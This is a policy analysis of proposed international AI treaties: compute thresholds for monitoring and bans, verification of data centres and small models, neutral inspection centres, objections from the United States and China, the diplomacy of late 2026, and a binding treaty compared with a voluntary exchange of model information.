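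Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in their July 2026 taxonomy. Four focus on verification methods and set no threshold. The others are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Hardware that needs monitoring or a licence |
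|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | More than 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No separate line | 10^25 FLOP | No line |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 operations per second, or about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s |

The lowest monitoring threshold is one-thousandth of the other two. Under the proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, a general model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the compute threshold for a licence. However, Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities, and they set no compute threshold for such changes. In principle, this could cover fine-tuning that uses little compute, but inspectors would first have to learn about the change.

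These proposals mostly address the danger of losing control of very powerful systems, which their supporters expect large training runs to produce. Large runs are also the ones states have some hope of detecting. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls, while tracking new chips and monitoring known ones hold up better. Yet they find that existing proposals pay more attention to chips already under supervision than to locating hidden ones.

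Arms control offers a precedent for exempting activities that are hard to verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where, as Scher and colleagues note, they were hard to detect. The treaty still ended most of the tests that spread fallout. An AI treaty that exempts small models could likewise achieve its main purpose, but its members would need another way to deal with a small model that helps design a virus.

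### What states could verify

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions. In their scenarios, developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They then judge what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

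States can already verify that partners are pooling resources in a joint project, because a shared institution lets them all see what it does. They can also share chips or knowledge about risks under existing kinds of agreement, if the sender accepts that the recipient might misuse them. States cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what a data centre computes, but Harack and colleagues expect this could become possible within five years. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where inspectors would need access to mobile devices that armies want to keep secret.

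Their optimism about data centres depends mainly on equipment outside the AI chips, such as devices that record hashes of network traffic. They think engineers might build and install these in as little as several months of focused work. New security features inside the chips would take years, and a rival state would struggle to check that the manufacturer had not added a hidden function.

Harack and colleagues consider the fine-tuning of small models nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread widely. They see two possible remedies. States could keep weights in a few secure places, but this does nothing about models already published. Developers could also build models that resist fine-tuning, a technique still at an early stage. If it worked, it would also make it harder for inspectors to use fine-tuning to bring out a model's hidden abilities.

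Verifying that a declaration is complete is harder still, because a state can show that it has a model by running it but can hardly show that it has no others. Harack and colleagues suggest using the limited supply of chips, since the more chip time inspectors can account for, the less remains for secret projects. This helps with large models, but the remaining chip time could still be enough to train many small ones. Suppose a state declares the equivalent of a million H100s and inspectors account for 99.9 per cent of their time over a year. The other 0.1 per cent equals 1,000 chips running all year. At the speeds used earlier for hidden clusters, they could train about 300 models of 10^23 FLOP each, or many more biological tools.

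### Keeping secrets during verification

Harack and colleagues propose that rival states build a shared data centre, preferably in a neutral country. Both would inspect the hardware, and both would have to consent before anything could enter or leave.

Suppose one state declares a protein model and claims that the model cannot predict which mutations help a virus evade immunity. It brings the weights to the neutral centre, and the other state brings a secret test. As in the sealed environment described earlier, the computers check the weights against a declared hash, run the test and release only the verdict. If the automated result is unclear, a human assessor can examine the material inside the centre and report only yes or no.

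The assessor would still remember what they had seen. Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors from working for governments or at leading AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live and work at an isolated site. Microsoft and Huawei have set milder precedents by letting governments inspect their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

A yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information, while the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model contain about 128 billion bits, so the verdict could not reveal the model itself. But if it showed that the model could predict immune escape, the rival would learn something secret about the first state's biodefence research. A government might therefore refuse the test even if its declaration was true.

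Harack and colleagues say that states could begin building a neutral centre now, but acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. The draft rules by Scher and colleagues need less new technology. Inspectors would examine data under supervision and could not take any away, and the host would log their access. Military and intelligence sites could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. Scher and colleagues recognise that other members might consider this unfair. It would also leave the least human inspection at the sites with the strongest reasons for secrecy.

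The register would also need protection. An attacker could use a complete list of small biological tools, with test results, to choose which ones to download. The members could give every government the hashes and a contact point but let only a small international staff see the test results. Intelligence agencies already share material on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the source's permission, and states could apply the same condition here.

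### American and Chinese objections

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also require the United States to give up its technological lead, as they admit, and would put Chinese inspectors inside American data centres.

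China has been friendlier to international institutions and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Its main complaint is about access to technology. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China opposed exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. Under the draft, members could normally buy chips from each other, but transfers of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both leading powers. The draft would also restrict research into better chips. China could reasonably fear that joining would make its disadvantage in chip-making permanent.

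Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary registration as a basis for their treaty. They also concede that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to accept such an agreement.

Smaller countries have their own objection. A French or Brazilian university would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Each leading power would also have a permanent veto over the technical body, while other members would have none.

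### The diplomacy of late 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pressed for a global system of AI governance. Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026) reports that he told a UN meeting in Geneva in July that AI was advancing faster than the world could manage. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that he asked member states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop, within a year, an inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight".

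UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested starting with common safety standards, a risk assessment system, and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. The risk assessment system could include declarations of dual-use models, but the reported appeal does not mention them. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to pursue the idea. Digi24 describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a major obstacle.

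The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has fewer participants and requires little of them. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

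The United States has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. The agreement President Trump reached with technology executives in September focused on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX favour a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose one.

### A binding treaty or a voluntary exchange

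A binding treaty on smaller models would have the best chance if it resembled the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the draft by Scher and colleagues. It would ban nothing, but it would require each state to pass a law making developers declare, for example, general models above 10^23 FLOP and biological tools on an agreed list. Each state would also have to send a summary to an international body and accept a limited number of inspections a year. Developers could not avoid declaring by moving to another member state, and a government that suspected a false filing would have a legal right to ask about it. Companies would also face similar paperwork in every member state.

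Negotiating a treaty could take many years. The Chemical Weapons Convention took decades, and Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to it until they had solved the problem of verification. A list of dangerous AI tools agreed at the start of such talks would be out of date by the end, so the treaty would need a technical body that could update the list without renegotiating the text.

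A few willing governments could start a voluntary exchange within months. They could share hashes of open-weight models that worry them, compare test results, and warn each other when a dangerous derivative appears on a download site. None of this requires a government to open its own laboratories. The British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, which showed that two states can assess a third country's open-weight model. Scher and colleagues also recommend reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

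The annual reports on biology show the weakness of such an exchange. Nearly half the members submit nothing in a typical year, and the reason can be anything from a secret programme to an understaffed ministry. A small group of allies would probably do better, but its reports would not cover the countries its members worry about most.

The voluntary exchange would provide most of what a treaty could for open-weight models, since any government can download the files and check them. Neither would help much with a secret military model trained on 16 chips, because the state would not list it and inspectors would be unlikely to find it. A treaty would add most for closed commercial models in countries that do not yet require declarations. Governments there could compel developers to file, and a treaty would oblige those governments to do so.
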